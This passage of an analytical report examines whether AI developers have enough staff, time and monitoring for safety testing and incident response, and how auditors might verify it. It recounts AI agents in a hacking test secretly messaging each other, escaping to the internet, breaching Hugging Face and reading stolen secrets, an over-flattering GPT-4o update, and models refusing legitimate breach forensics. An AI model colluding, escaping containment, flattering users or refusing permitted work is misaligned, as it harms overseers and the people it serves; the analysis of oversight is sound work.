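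In four weeks, 150 people supply 600 person-weeks, more than the 552 that the twelve evaluators in the earlier example supply in a year of 46 working weeks. Anthropic evidently thought the product engineers could do enough security work to justify stopping their product work. It could have moved some of them earlier. Anthropic attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems that it had described in previous system cards. So it knew about part of the problem before the incidents, though not necessarily how to fix it.

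Adler welcomed the pauses that summer but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought serious preventive controls were still missing. If he was right, the companies had not yet made full use of the time they had gained.

### The six-week delay

The pretraining delay that Anthropic announced in November will last until at least January. It is partly meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay, and that the company had decided the next generation required a higher standard than it had yet reached.

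Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests and answers, were not good enough. It had limited the internal use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. In these cases, Anthropic gave unfinished work more time, but it is unclear from them whether the teams had been too small or the task had turned out harder than expected.

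The delay may have cost Anthropic less than its earlier arguments implied. According to Gallagher, the old policy could have required a commercially devastating slowdown. Yet Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This pause evidently didn't alarm investors, though a share price can move for many reasons and investors may react differently to a pause with no end date.

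The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks.

That estimate does not measure how much safety work Anthropic can do in the meantime. Its security staff have six more weeks before the next model's weights exist, and the employees it has moved to alignment can keep working after January. But safety researchers who need to solve a problem before any model has dangerous capabilities gain only two or three days. The delay therefore helps most with preparing for one particular model.

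Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving later ones. If the company did this throughout a period of rapid AI progress, Lifland expects that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the delay to superintelligence would be 37 days. This estimate also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it does not independently confirm Lifland's. Gould and Bostock find that the effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous frontier model, which is only slightly worse.

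The mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) he likens the overall proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's experiment is less than a quarter of the minimum he recommends for everyone. Fourteen days is also short for testing, because it contains only ten business days. An evaluation that needs 20 business days would have a coverage ratio of 0.5, unless testers start on earlier checkpoints.

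Outsiders cannot easily confirm that the pretraining delay changed Anthropic's plans. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic has brought in METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators with "employee-like access" to its models. If that access extends to training schedules and computing logs, the evaluators could give a better answer by comparing the original plan for November with how the computers were actually used.

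## Do developers have the staff to respond when something goes wrong?

A developer can delay a release until testing is finished, but it can't choose when an incident begins. To respond well, it needs people available at any hour who understand the problem and have the authority to stop it. In the two incidents that OpenAI has described in most detail, staff worked on the problem even on weekends, and the best-documented failures were bad decisions. It is much less clear whether any developer could handle two serious incidents at once.

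### What round-the-clock cover takes

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each (168 ÷ 40). If each works 46 weeks a year, the number rises to 4.7. Half an hour of overlap at each of three daily shift changes brings it to 5.0, and if sickness and training take another four weeks per person, it reaches 5.5.

One person on duty is rarely enough, because incidents require different kinds of expertise. In its technical report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI writes that recognising new kinds of agent behaviour can require specialists in alignment, safety, security and post-training (the later stages of training that shape a model's behaviour). Keeping one of each on duty at all times would take about 22 people.

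An on-call rotation, in which specialists do their normal jobs and take turns carrying a pager, is cheaper than staffing every shift. Six security engineers could each be on call one week in six. But the response starts more slowly at night, and an engineer who has spent the night on an alert will not get much testing done the next day.

Two simultaneous incidents can overwhelm a team that copes well with one. Suppose an incident needs three people at all times: someone in charge, a security engineer and an expert on the model. It then requires 3 × 168 = 504 person-hours a week. A team of 16 has about 14 people at work in an average week, who supply 560 hours at 40 hours each, so its coverage ratio (hours supplied divided by hours needed) is 1.11. A second incident of the same size doubles the need to 1,008 hours and cuts the ratio to 0.56. Even if all 14 worked 60-hour weeks, the ratio would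 be only 0.83.

If a developer has six incidents a year at random times and each lasts two weeks, a new incident would begin while another is open about once a year. The incidents last 12 weeks in total, so the average number under way at any time is 12 ÷ 52 = 0.23. The chance that a given incident begins while another is open is therefore 1 − e^(−0.23), or about 21%.

Incidents also happen close together. OpenAI was still investigating the Hugging Face breach when it had to tighten security around Astra. Within weeks of the breach, Meta, like Anthropic, said that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

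Outside help may be scarce when something goes wrong. Anthropic wanted METR to review its incidents, and METR also investigated the breach for OpenAI with another research group, Redwood Research. METR had already declined to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, which OpenAI attributed partly to METR's limited capacity and partly to a longer-term project the two organizations were working on.

### What companies say about their emergency plans

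For its summer 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies which of five emergency measures they had in place. Companies could tick any that applied, tick "none of the above" or write their own answer.

| Measure | Z.ai | OpenAI (free text) | Anthropic (free text) | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours, tested in the past year | Yes | Can roll back "rapidly"; cites a 2025 case | Links only | Blank | Blank |
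| Can restrict a model's abilities worldwide, tested in the past year | Yes | Can do so; mentions no test | Links only | Blank | Blank |
| Held a full live drill in the past year | Yes | Not mentioned | Links only | Blank | Blank |
| Has a written plan with a named commander and a 24-hour duty roster | Yes | Has plans, response leads and on-call rotations; mentions no 24-hour roster | Links only | Blank | Blank |
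| Has 24-hour contacts with government agencies for specific risks | Yes | Not mentioned | Links only | Blank | Blank |

Anthropic's links lead to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its compliance framework and its transparency pages. The table of answers has no column for xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

A company that left an answer blank may still have the measure. Google DeepMind and Meta answered other questions in the survey, so they evidently either skipped this one on purpose or overlooked it. OpenAI may also hold drills that it did not mention.

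Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu, gave the only complete answer, but offered no evidence to support it. It also told the Institute that its safety centre had "10+" technical staff. If the number is close to ten, keeping one position staffed around the clock would take about half of them. Z.ai might fill the roster with engineers from elsewhere in the company, as OpenAI says it does through rotations that include several departments. An unannounced drill would be much better evidence of Z.ai's ability to respond than its answer to the Institute.

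### Where a slow response loses time

How quickly someone looks at an alarm depends mostly on staffing. How quickly they then decide what to do depends more on what they know, the rules and who may stop the work. How quickly the decision is carried out depends largely on engineering.

Staffing can still affect the decision. A tired responder with ten alerts already open is more likely to dismiss the next one, and without the right specialist on the roster, the decision can fall to someone who doesn't recognise the danger. A bad decision therefore doesn't rule out understaffing. But if several people had time to examine a problem and chose not to act, more staff would probably not have helped.

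### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and made it too agreeable. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence of events:

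- Before launch: automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the update. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway.
- Thursday, April 24, to Friday, April 25: OpenAI released the update to all users.
- Sunday, April 27: after two days of monitoring, staff concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm.
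- Monday, April 28: OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
- Friday, May 2: OpenAI published a detailed explanation, a few days after its first notice.

OpenAI staff watched the model over the weekend and acted on the day the problem became clear. A larger team might have recognised it on Saturday, but much of the evidence came from users, who needed time to notice and complain.

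OpenAI made the more serious mistake before launch, when it put trial users' approval ahead of its own experts' doubts. It calls the decision to release the model "the wrong call". The experts had done their work, so this was a failure of judgement. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. It has not said whether those researchers lacked the time to create one or nobody had made it a priority.

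OpenAI cited this rollback to the Future of Life Institute as proof that it could withdraw a model quickly. The rollback doesn't meet the standard in the Institute's question, because it took about twice the 12 hours allowed and was more than a year old when OpenAI answered. OpenAI deliberately worked slowly to keep the service stable, so it might move faster if a model were dangerous, and a recent test would show whether it can.

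### The breach of Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach was harder to detect because no customer was using the main model involved. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. Agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages in an internal system. They eventually reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face while searching for the test's answers.

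The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message system, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message system |
| Saturday, June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
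| Sunday, July 5 | Another alert followed an outage of the internal system | Responders took the system offline that day and began repairs |
| Tuesday, July 7 | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| Wednesday, July 8 | Agents reached the internet again | |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | |
| Thursday, July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | The next day, OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
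| Sunday, July 19 | A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| Monday, July 20 | | OpenAI linked its models to the breach, told Hugging Face and blocked the test entirely |
| Tuesday, July 21 | | OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach |
| July 23–29 | | OpenAI shut down the related models, the last of them on July 29 |

The alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came on weekends, and someone investigated each one, so OpenAI had at least some weekend cover. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, its responders found the message system and understood that agents were using it, but judged that the test could continue.

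The people on call may have lacked the right knowledge. OpenAI does not say how many there were that day, what they specialised in or whether they knew what the other team had seen in May. A security engineer might reasonably have thought that strange network activity during a hacking test was part of the test. If nobody on call understood how AI agents behave, OpenAI had a staffing gap as well as a lapse in judgement, and a second security engineer would not have filled that gap.

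Earlier findings also failed to reach the leaders who handled the July 5 incident. They did not realize that agents were cooperating, although one team had seen signs of it in May and on-call staff had seen more in June. A roster with three shifts a day has 21 handovers a week, and such a detail can be lost at any of them. Adding staff can make this worse unless someone keeps a shared record of what each shift has found.

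Restarting the tests so quickly on July 7 was probably the most damaging decision after June 27. Responders had repaired the weaknesses they knew about, but OpenAI now says it did not yet understand the broader implications. Within a day, the agents had found another way out. The company could have kept the tests off while it investigated. It has not explained why it resumed them after two days. The reason could have been pressure to finish the tests or confidence in the repairs.

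Thin staffing is a more plausible explanation for part of the delay on July 19. Responders began stopping the tests five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. During that time, at 14:43, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. It was a Sunday, and the right people may have been hard to reach. The responders may also have spent those hours working out what the alert meant. Knowing when someone first looked at the alert would best separate the two explanations, but OpenAI's timeline doesn't record it.

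OpenAI disclosed its involvement a day after discovering it, but took longer to disclose some important details. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The company did not mention the June 27 alert, which it made public on August 26, 60 days after it occurred.

### What a 30-minute rule changes

OpenAI has since set up its monitoring of models' written reasoning to page researchers and security engineers automatically. For the most severe alerts, they must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is a false alarm. If this rule had covered the July 19 alert and the system had paged someone immediately, the tests would have stopped by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

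The rule helps with both thin staffing and poor judgement. Staff would need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on June 27 they needed a reason to stop it. A responder who does not understand what is happening can still follow the rule. If there are too few responders, research stops more often, but a dangerous run does not continue just because nobody has had time to examine it.

However, false alarms could take up a lot of staff time. A responder who spends the full 30 minutes on each severe alert can handle 16 in an eight-hour shift. If 20 arrive, four runs must pause or a second person must help. Managers who dislike the interruptions might then raise the threshold for a severe alert, which would weaken the rule. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems. These wouldn't have to wait for a person, but someone would still need to investigate afterwards.

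Responding quickly also depends on monitoring the dangerous work. OpenAI was already monitoring models' reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in the tests that led to its models breaching Hugging Face. It estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards that would block hacking, because they would have hidden the models' full ability, but a monitor that only watches would not have interfered in this way. Extending monitoring does take computing power, as well as staff to answer the alerts.

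### How much work one incident creates

A few people may be able to stop an incident, but investigating it and repairing the damage can take many more. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events. At two minutes per event, that would take one person about 570 hours, or 14 working weeks. Hugging Face used AI agents to finish in hours what would usually take days.

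Hugging Face's team first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work" because of their safety guardrails (Fortune, 2026). The requests contained real attack commands, and the guardrails could not tell the victim of an attack from an attacker. The team switched to an open-weight model from Z.ai that it could run on its own computers. A team whose response plan relies on AI to make up for a small staff therefore needs a model it has already tested on this kind of work.

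Hugging Face also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, according to an article for the security training organisation SANS by Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the breach. Its staff could not tell leftover test code from the hidden tools that intruders leave behind, so rebuilding was safer than cleaning up.

Hugging Face also changed its alert system so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The intruders had spread through its systems over a weekend, which suggests that weekend cover had been a weakness, though the company does not say so. Lee points to a different problem, which is that each of the agents' early probes looked too minor to escalate. Extra weekend staff would not have caught these probes, because the system sent no warnings about them.

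OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, paused some training and moved staff from across the company to security, safety and alignment. On August 26, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, was still on hold. Like Anthropic that summer, OpenAI found extra responders by stopping other work, but engineers reassigned days after a breach arrive too late to handle the first alert.

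### Flagged accounts and the people who review them

Developers also have to respond to dangerous users, and a shortage of staff for this work would probably show up as a backlog of flagged accounts. Clear public evidence of such a backlog at a frontier developer is hard to find. The best-known case of a missed warning appears to have resulted from a decision rather than a backlog.

In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. Human reviewers examine such conversations and can contact the police if there is an immediate risk of serious physical harm. The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees discussed whether to contact the police and that management decided against it. OpenAI banned the account. Months later the user became the suspect in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge,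 British Columbia, that killed eight people and injured 27.

OpenAI said the account had not met its threshold of a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others", according to The Standard. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town (Fortune, 2026). A team struggling with a backlog could hardly have spared a dozen people to debate one account. The reviewers found the warning in time, and some wanted to act on it, so the delay came from the company's threshold and how management applied it.

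OpenAI then changed its policy. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that it would have sent the messages to the police under the new policy. This suggests that the old policy, not the number of reviewers, kept OpenAI from reporting them.

But a broader rule can also create a staffing problem. Suppose one in every million of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 had needed a 30-minute review. Those 500 reviews would have taken 250 hours a week, or about six full-time reviewers. If a lower threshold had flagged ten users per million, the company would have needed about 63. Without more reviewers or faster reviews, most of the flagged accounts would have been left waiting for review.

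## What can outsiders learn from published information?

Researchers have scored AI companies' published safety promises and practices in three large studies. The scores are a reasonable guide to how well each company documents its safety work, but a very poor guide to whether it has enough staff, time and computing power for it. In the most recent survey, only Z.ai gave a number for its technical safety staff.

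### How documents become scores

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators. A company passed an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised. Two authors independently judged all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 363 (76%). The whole team discussed the rest.

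OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. Wang and colleagues give the average as 52% in the published abstract and 53% in the full paper. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17% in the abstract but 23% in the results. That gap appears to come from Palantir, which passed all three weight-security indicators by default because, as far as Wang and colleagues knew, it did not develop frontier models. Counting Palantir as zero brings the average back to 17%. Default passes also raised the scores for watermarking, because many companies had no audio or image models to watermark.

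*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the researchers work at the nonprofit SaferAI. They gave partial marks for each criterion. On whether a company has an executive in charge of risk, for example, Anthropic scored 75% for describing a similar post in detail, three companies scored 25% for mentioning a related role, and the median was zero. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

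They also calculated a "peer ceiling" by combining the best scores any company achieved on each criterion. Suppose two criteria count equally, and one company scores 80% and 0% while another scores 0% and 60%. Neither company averages more than 40%, but the peer ceiling is 70%. For the 12 real frameworks, it was 54%, three times the median score.

The ceiling can help show whether companies lack a method or aren't using a known one. In risk governance, the ceiling was 75% and the median 20%, so at least one company had worked out how to do most of what the others left out. In risk analysis, the ceiling was only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary practices may still be under development.

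The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected the evidence, and seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Reviewers called the leading companies' weakened pledges to pause development a "moving goalpost". Because the individual grades are confidential and the weights are not fixed, outsiders can't work out how much one piece of evidence changed a company's result.

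| | White House commitments | Safety frameworks | Safety practices in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Items | 30 indicators | 65 criteria | 37 indicators |
| Evidence | Companies' own public documents | Published frameworks | Public information and a survey |
| Marking | Pass or fail | Percentage for each criterion | Letter grade for each domain |
| Best result | 83% (OpenAI) | 34% (Anthropic) | C+ (Anthropic) |
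| Typical result | 52–53% (average) | 18% (median) | D- (median) |

### One indicator, from evidence to mark

One of the White House indicators comes close to measuring capacity. Companies agreed to "empowering trust and safety teams". In their detailed criteria, Wang and colleagues interpret this as giving a named team "sufficient resources and authority" to monitor and address risks, but elsewhere they write that either one can be enough.

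Only Google and Inflection passed. Google's trust and safety team carries out ethics reviews and impact assessments before launches, and Inflection's safety team has the authority to block malicious users and put safeguards in place. This is evidence of the teams' authority, but no staff numbers or budgets are cited for either company. Google would have received the same mark regardless of how many people carried out its reviews.

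The evidence for Inflection was a policy document from 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including its chief executive, so the team may have been much smaller by the end of the study period.

OpenAI failed this indicator because the authors found a safety committee in its documents but no trust and safety team. Anthropic failed because the authors found no evidence that it empowered such a team. A fail means only that they did not find enough public evidence, so both companies may have had larger teams than Inflection.

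### Which indicators measure capacity?

None of the other 29 White House indicators covers the resources behind a company's safety work. Three cover red-teaming, but they don't specify how much is enough. Cohere and Nvidia each got one point on the external red-teaming indicator for taking part in a public challenge in 2023, and OpenAI got one point for setting up a network of outside experts. Wang and colleagues point out that the commitments don't specify how much red-teaming the White House wanted.

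Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written and warn that written commitments may not reflect practice. A company with a median score could therefore triple it by copying its competitors' best passages, without hiring anyone. If those passages promised more tests, its coverage ratio would fall as its score rose.

The Future of Life Institute does not mention staff numbers, working hours or computing power in the definitions of any of its 37 indicators. It comes closest in its elicitation indicator, where it writes that a "well-resourced approach" shows a credible commitment to finding risks. But the evidence for this indicator is mostly a list of techniques, such as giving the model tools or more attempts.

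Published information includes some useful numbers. For example, Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts red-team Claude Opus 4.7. But outsiders can't tell how much work this involved without knowing the experts' hours. It could be 11 expert-days if each spent one day on it, or 165 if each spent three working weeks.

The institute again asked how long outside testers had access to a model before release. The published table gives only two answers, both "more than two weeks". These answers help measure outsiders' access, but a developer's own evaluators may have had more or less time.

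Outsiders can learn more by comparing what a company reports for successive models. The institute found no controlled trials with human volunteers for any of the nine companies' flagship models. Anthropic had run two such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but none for Opus 4.7. These trials take a lot of skilled labour, so a team short of people might drop them first. But Anthropic considered Opus 4.7 less capable than its earlier Mythos Preview, and may reasonably have decided that another trial would add little. The omission doesn't prove a shortage, but outsiders can ask Anthropic why it ran no trials for Opus 4.7.

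### What companies said about their teams

In its survey, the institute asked companies to list their technical safety teams and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff in each, counting each person once. It also asked how fully they had implemented their safety frameworks. Five of the nine companies returned the survey.

| Company | Framework status | Technical safety staff | Grade for safety frameworks |
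|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Fully implemented | Blank | C |
| Anthropic | Substantially implemented | Names teams, gives no number | B- |
| Meta | Substantially implemented | Names teams, gives no number | C- |
| OpenAI | Implementation in progress | Names two leaders and eight subteams or projects, gives no number | C+ |
| Z.ai | No framework published | "10+" | D- |

Secrecy alone does not easily explain the missing numbers. Competitors would learn much less from a total headcount than from the details of a company's research, and OpenAI was willing to list what its teams work on. The companies may worry that a small number would look bad, or that competitors would count their own safety staff more generously. Without these numbers, outsiders cannot use the survey to compare the sizes of the leading companies' safety teams.

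The answers on implementation are also hard to compare. Google DeepMind wrote that it had implemented everything required by its policy "and the risks we have detected". Its answer therefore doesn't cover safeguards it would need only for a more dangerous model. Anthropic and Meta chose an option under which they were supposed to say which parts were unfinished, but their published answers don't list any.

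A company can also implement its framework fully because it promised little. Google DeepMind reported the most complete implementation, but reviewers gave its framework a lower grade than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. And a company can have a procedure that works for one release but too few people to run it for three releases in the same month.

Reviewers raised the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly because both had dedicated safety teams. Alibaba Cloud did not return the survey and so gave no headcount there, which suggests that having a team mattered more than its size.

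The published survey also contains at least one apparent mistake. The same long answer about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in both the Google DeepMind and OpenAI columns. Anyone relying on a single answer should check it with the company.

### High scores with too few people

OpenAI's Superalignment team shows how a company can score well while one of its safety teams lacks resources. Wang and colleagues considered evidence up to the end of 2024. By then, OpenAI had closed the team, which had reportedly received far less computing power than the company had promised. OpenAI still ranked first, and it passed the indicator on advancing safety research because it had developed its Preparedness Framework.

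The paper deliberately excluded leaks and news reports to judge every company on what it chose to publish. This rule treats companies consistently, but it excludes much of the evidence that a company is short of resources. The paper also didn't assess the promise of computing power, which was not one of the White House commitments.

A developer with too few evaluators can outscore one with more than enough. Suppose two developers each need 480 person-weeks a year for testing. The first has six evaluators who supply 276 person-weeks, a coverage ratio of 0.58. It publishes a detailed framework and answers every survey. The second has 30 evaluators who supply 1,380 person-weeks, a ratio of 2.9, but it publishes almost nothing. The first developer would probably score much higher in all three studies, even though it cannot finish its tests.

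The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Its reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which did not return the survey. xAI may have no such team, or may have one it does not describe.

Scores may still be weakly related to resources. The six Frontier Model Forum members that Wang and colleagues scored averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The six include some of the richest companies in the world, which can probably afford both more safety staff and more people to write about safety, so their higher scores could reflect either or both.

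### Objections from companies, and the publisher's views

Mistral objected to the index after receiving the lowest score. It told Axios that the method penalised open-weight models, whose customers can add the safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). It also argued that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe.

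This is a fair objection to grading Mistral on safeguards that its customers are supposed to provide. It doesn't explain why Mistral had no safety framework, though it had promised to publish one when it signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. Z.ai had signed the same commitments and had not published one either.

Other companies have claimed to meet commitments that the scorers thought they had missed. Meta said that publishing material about its models fulfilled the White House commitment on sharing information, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing information beyond what was already public. Such disagreements are likely when a promise is vague.

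The index's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, also has strong views. Axios notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several prominent members of its panel share its concerns. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Companies earn credit on one of the 37 indicators for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be made safe, and on another for completing the institute's own survey.

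These views may have made the grades harsher, particularly for companies' plans to control superhuman AI. They matter less for the survey answers, which the companies wrote themselves. The framework study isn't fully independent support for the index either, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence when it assessed safety frameworks.

### Job adverts, staff profiles and departures

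An outsider can try to estimate the size of a developer's safety team from indirect evidence, such as professional networking profiles, but each assumption adds uncertainty. Suppose someone finds 12 people with safety-related job titles at a developer. If 60% to 90% of the team have public profiles, the team has between 13 and 20 people. If 50% to 80% of the team work on promised tests, the developer has between 7 and 16 evaluators. For a workload of 480 person-weeks, the coverage ratio could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.53, so the outsider could not tell whether the team was too small.

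Transfers within a company are also slow to appear in profiles. Many of the product engineers Anthropic moved to security work in August 2026 may have kept their old job titles. Contractors and people who avoid publicity may not appear at all.

Job adverts show which skills a company wants, and sometimes which promise the new employee would work on. But an advert can mean that a team is growing, that somebody has left or that the company is always looking for good candidates. One advert may also lead to several hires. A lack of adverts can mean that the team is full or that the company has stopped hiring.

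A well-known person's departure is easy to notice, but replacements often get no attention. Simple counts of departures can also make some moves look worse than they are, because they leave out what the person did next. Wojciech Zaremba, for example, a cofounder of OpenAI, left the company to lead its nonprofit foundation's work on AI resilience, which includes funding for independent testing and safety research.

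Departures are most informative when people explain why they left. When Jan Leike left OpenAI, he wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power, which outsiders could not have learned by counting the company's safety researchers. But silence is weak evidence that a team had what it needed, because some companies restrict what former employees may say. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta has enforced an agreement that bars criticism of the company.

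Indirect evidence is strongest when it concerns a particular specialist and a particular promise. Suppose a developer promises virology tests for every major model, its only known virologist leaves, and an advert for a replacement stays open through two releases. If the system cards for those releases also list fewer virology tests than earlier cards did, a staff shortage becomes a plausible explanation. The developer could still rebut that explanation by showing that a contractor did the work.

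## How could an outside auditor verify the reserve behind each promise?

Banks and nuclear plants already have to prove that they hold a reserve, and an outside auditor could apply much of the same method to AI developers. The auditor would compare the staff, time and computing power behind each promise with what the promise needs, then check whether enough would remain in an emergency. The biggest difficulty is that there is no agreement on how much safety testing is enough.

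### Thirty days of withdrawals

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, created the liquidity coverage ratio after the 2008 financial crisis. A bank divides the assets it could quickly turn into cash by the net cash that would leave it during 30 days of severe stress. This stress includes depositors withdrawing money, lenders cutting off funding and customers drawing on credit the bank had promised them. The Committee's *LCR20 Calculation* (2019) requires the ratio to be at least 100% in normal times.

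The Basel Committee's *LCR30 High-quality liquid assets* (2019) counts only "unencumbered" assets toward a bank's liquidity reserve, broadly meaning those the bank has not already pledged to someone else. At an AI developer, the equivalent is a specialist with no other work promised for the same weeks.

Banks report the ratio at least monthly, and must tell their supervisor immediately if it falls below 100% or they expect it to. During a crisis they may spend the reserve, even if that takes the ratio below the minimum. An auditor should treat developers the same way. A safety team with nobody to spare during an incident should still pass if it had a reserve when the incident began.

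Credit Suisse put its average ratio at about 150% in mid-March 2023, yet it needed emergency support that week, and the authorities arranged its sale to UBS on March 19. Customers had been withdrawing money faster than the standard scenario assumes. A developer's ratio would be just as misleading if the auditor assumed too mild an emergency.

### Operators in the control room

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a minimum number of licensed operators for each shift. It based the numbers on several studies by its own staff, the industry and others. A senior operator must be in the control room whenever a reactor is running, and a licensed operator must be at the controls.

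The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) describes how plants broke this rule. At Hope Creek in 1992, two supervisors left by different exits, each thinking the other would stay. At Byron in 1993, the control room had no senior operator for about 22 minutes while one reactor was at full power, and the remaining operators noticed only when a colleague called to speak to the person in charge. At Shearon Harris in 1994, both licensed reactor operators left the control room for about four minutes, leaving a senior operator with three unlicensed trainees.

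The plants blamed human error, poor communication and false perceptions of adequate staffing, among other causes. None of these lapses would have appeared on a roster. At Shearon Harris, an auditor counting the people in the room would also have missed the problem, because four were present but only one had a licence. Still, the rule was exact enough for everyone to recognise a four-minute breach, whereas AI developers have no comparable number to breach.

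Newer rules in the US Code of Federal Regulations are a more useful model. Operators of some new reactors write their own staffing plan, which proposes the number of staff, their positions and their qualifications. They must also explain how engineers will help in situations the procedures do not cover. Once the plan is approved, they must maintain that staffing. Older plants can ask for an exemption from the standard minimum, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission then checks whether their staffing plan and supporting analyses justify it.

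### Exercises with inspectors watching

Appendix E to Part 50 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets minimum requirements for nuclear plants' emergency plans. Each plant must hold an exercise every two years, and federal inspectors evaluate it. Over time the scenarios became predictable, often ending in a large release of radiation, so participants could prepare for them in advance. In 2011 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its rules to require more varied scenarios.

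A surprise drill would be easier to run at an AI developer than at a nuclear plant, because an auditor could trigger a realistic alert without stopping any machinery. The scenario should be ambiguous, like the alert of June 27, 2026, after which OpenAI's on-call staff let a hacking test continue. A drill with an obvious catastrophe would not test that kind of decision.

### Starting from the developer's own plan

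Bank supervisors can estimate withdrawals from past crises, but an auditor of AI developers has little such history. Specialists are also not interchangeable, as money is, so the auditor needs a separate ratio for each scarce skill.

Without an agreed minimum, a developer can improve its ratio by planning less work. Suppose a team can supply 48 person-weeks before a release and the evaluation plan needs 60, a ratio of 0.8. If the developer cuts the plan to 40 person-weeks, the ratio rises to 1.2 even though the team has no more time available. To prevent this, the auditor should obtain the plan well before the release, compare it with the hours that earlier releases took, and publish any large cut along with the ratio.

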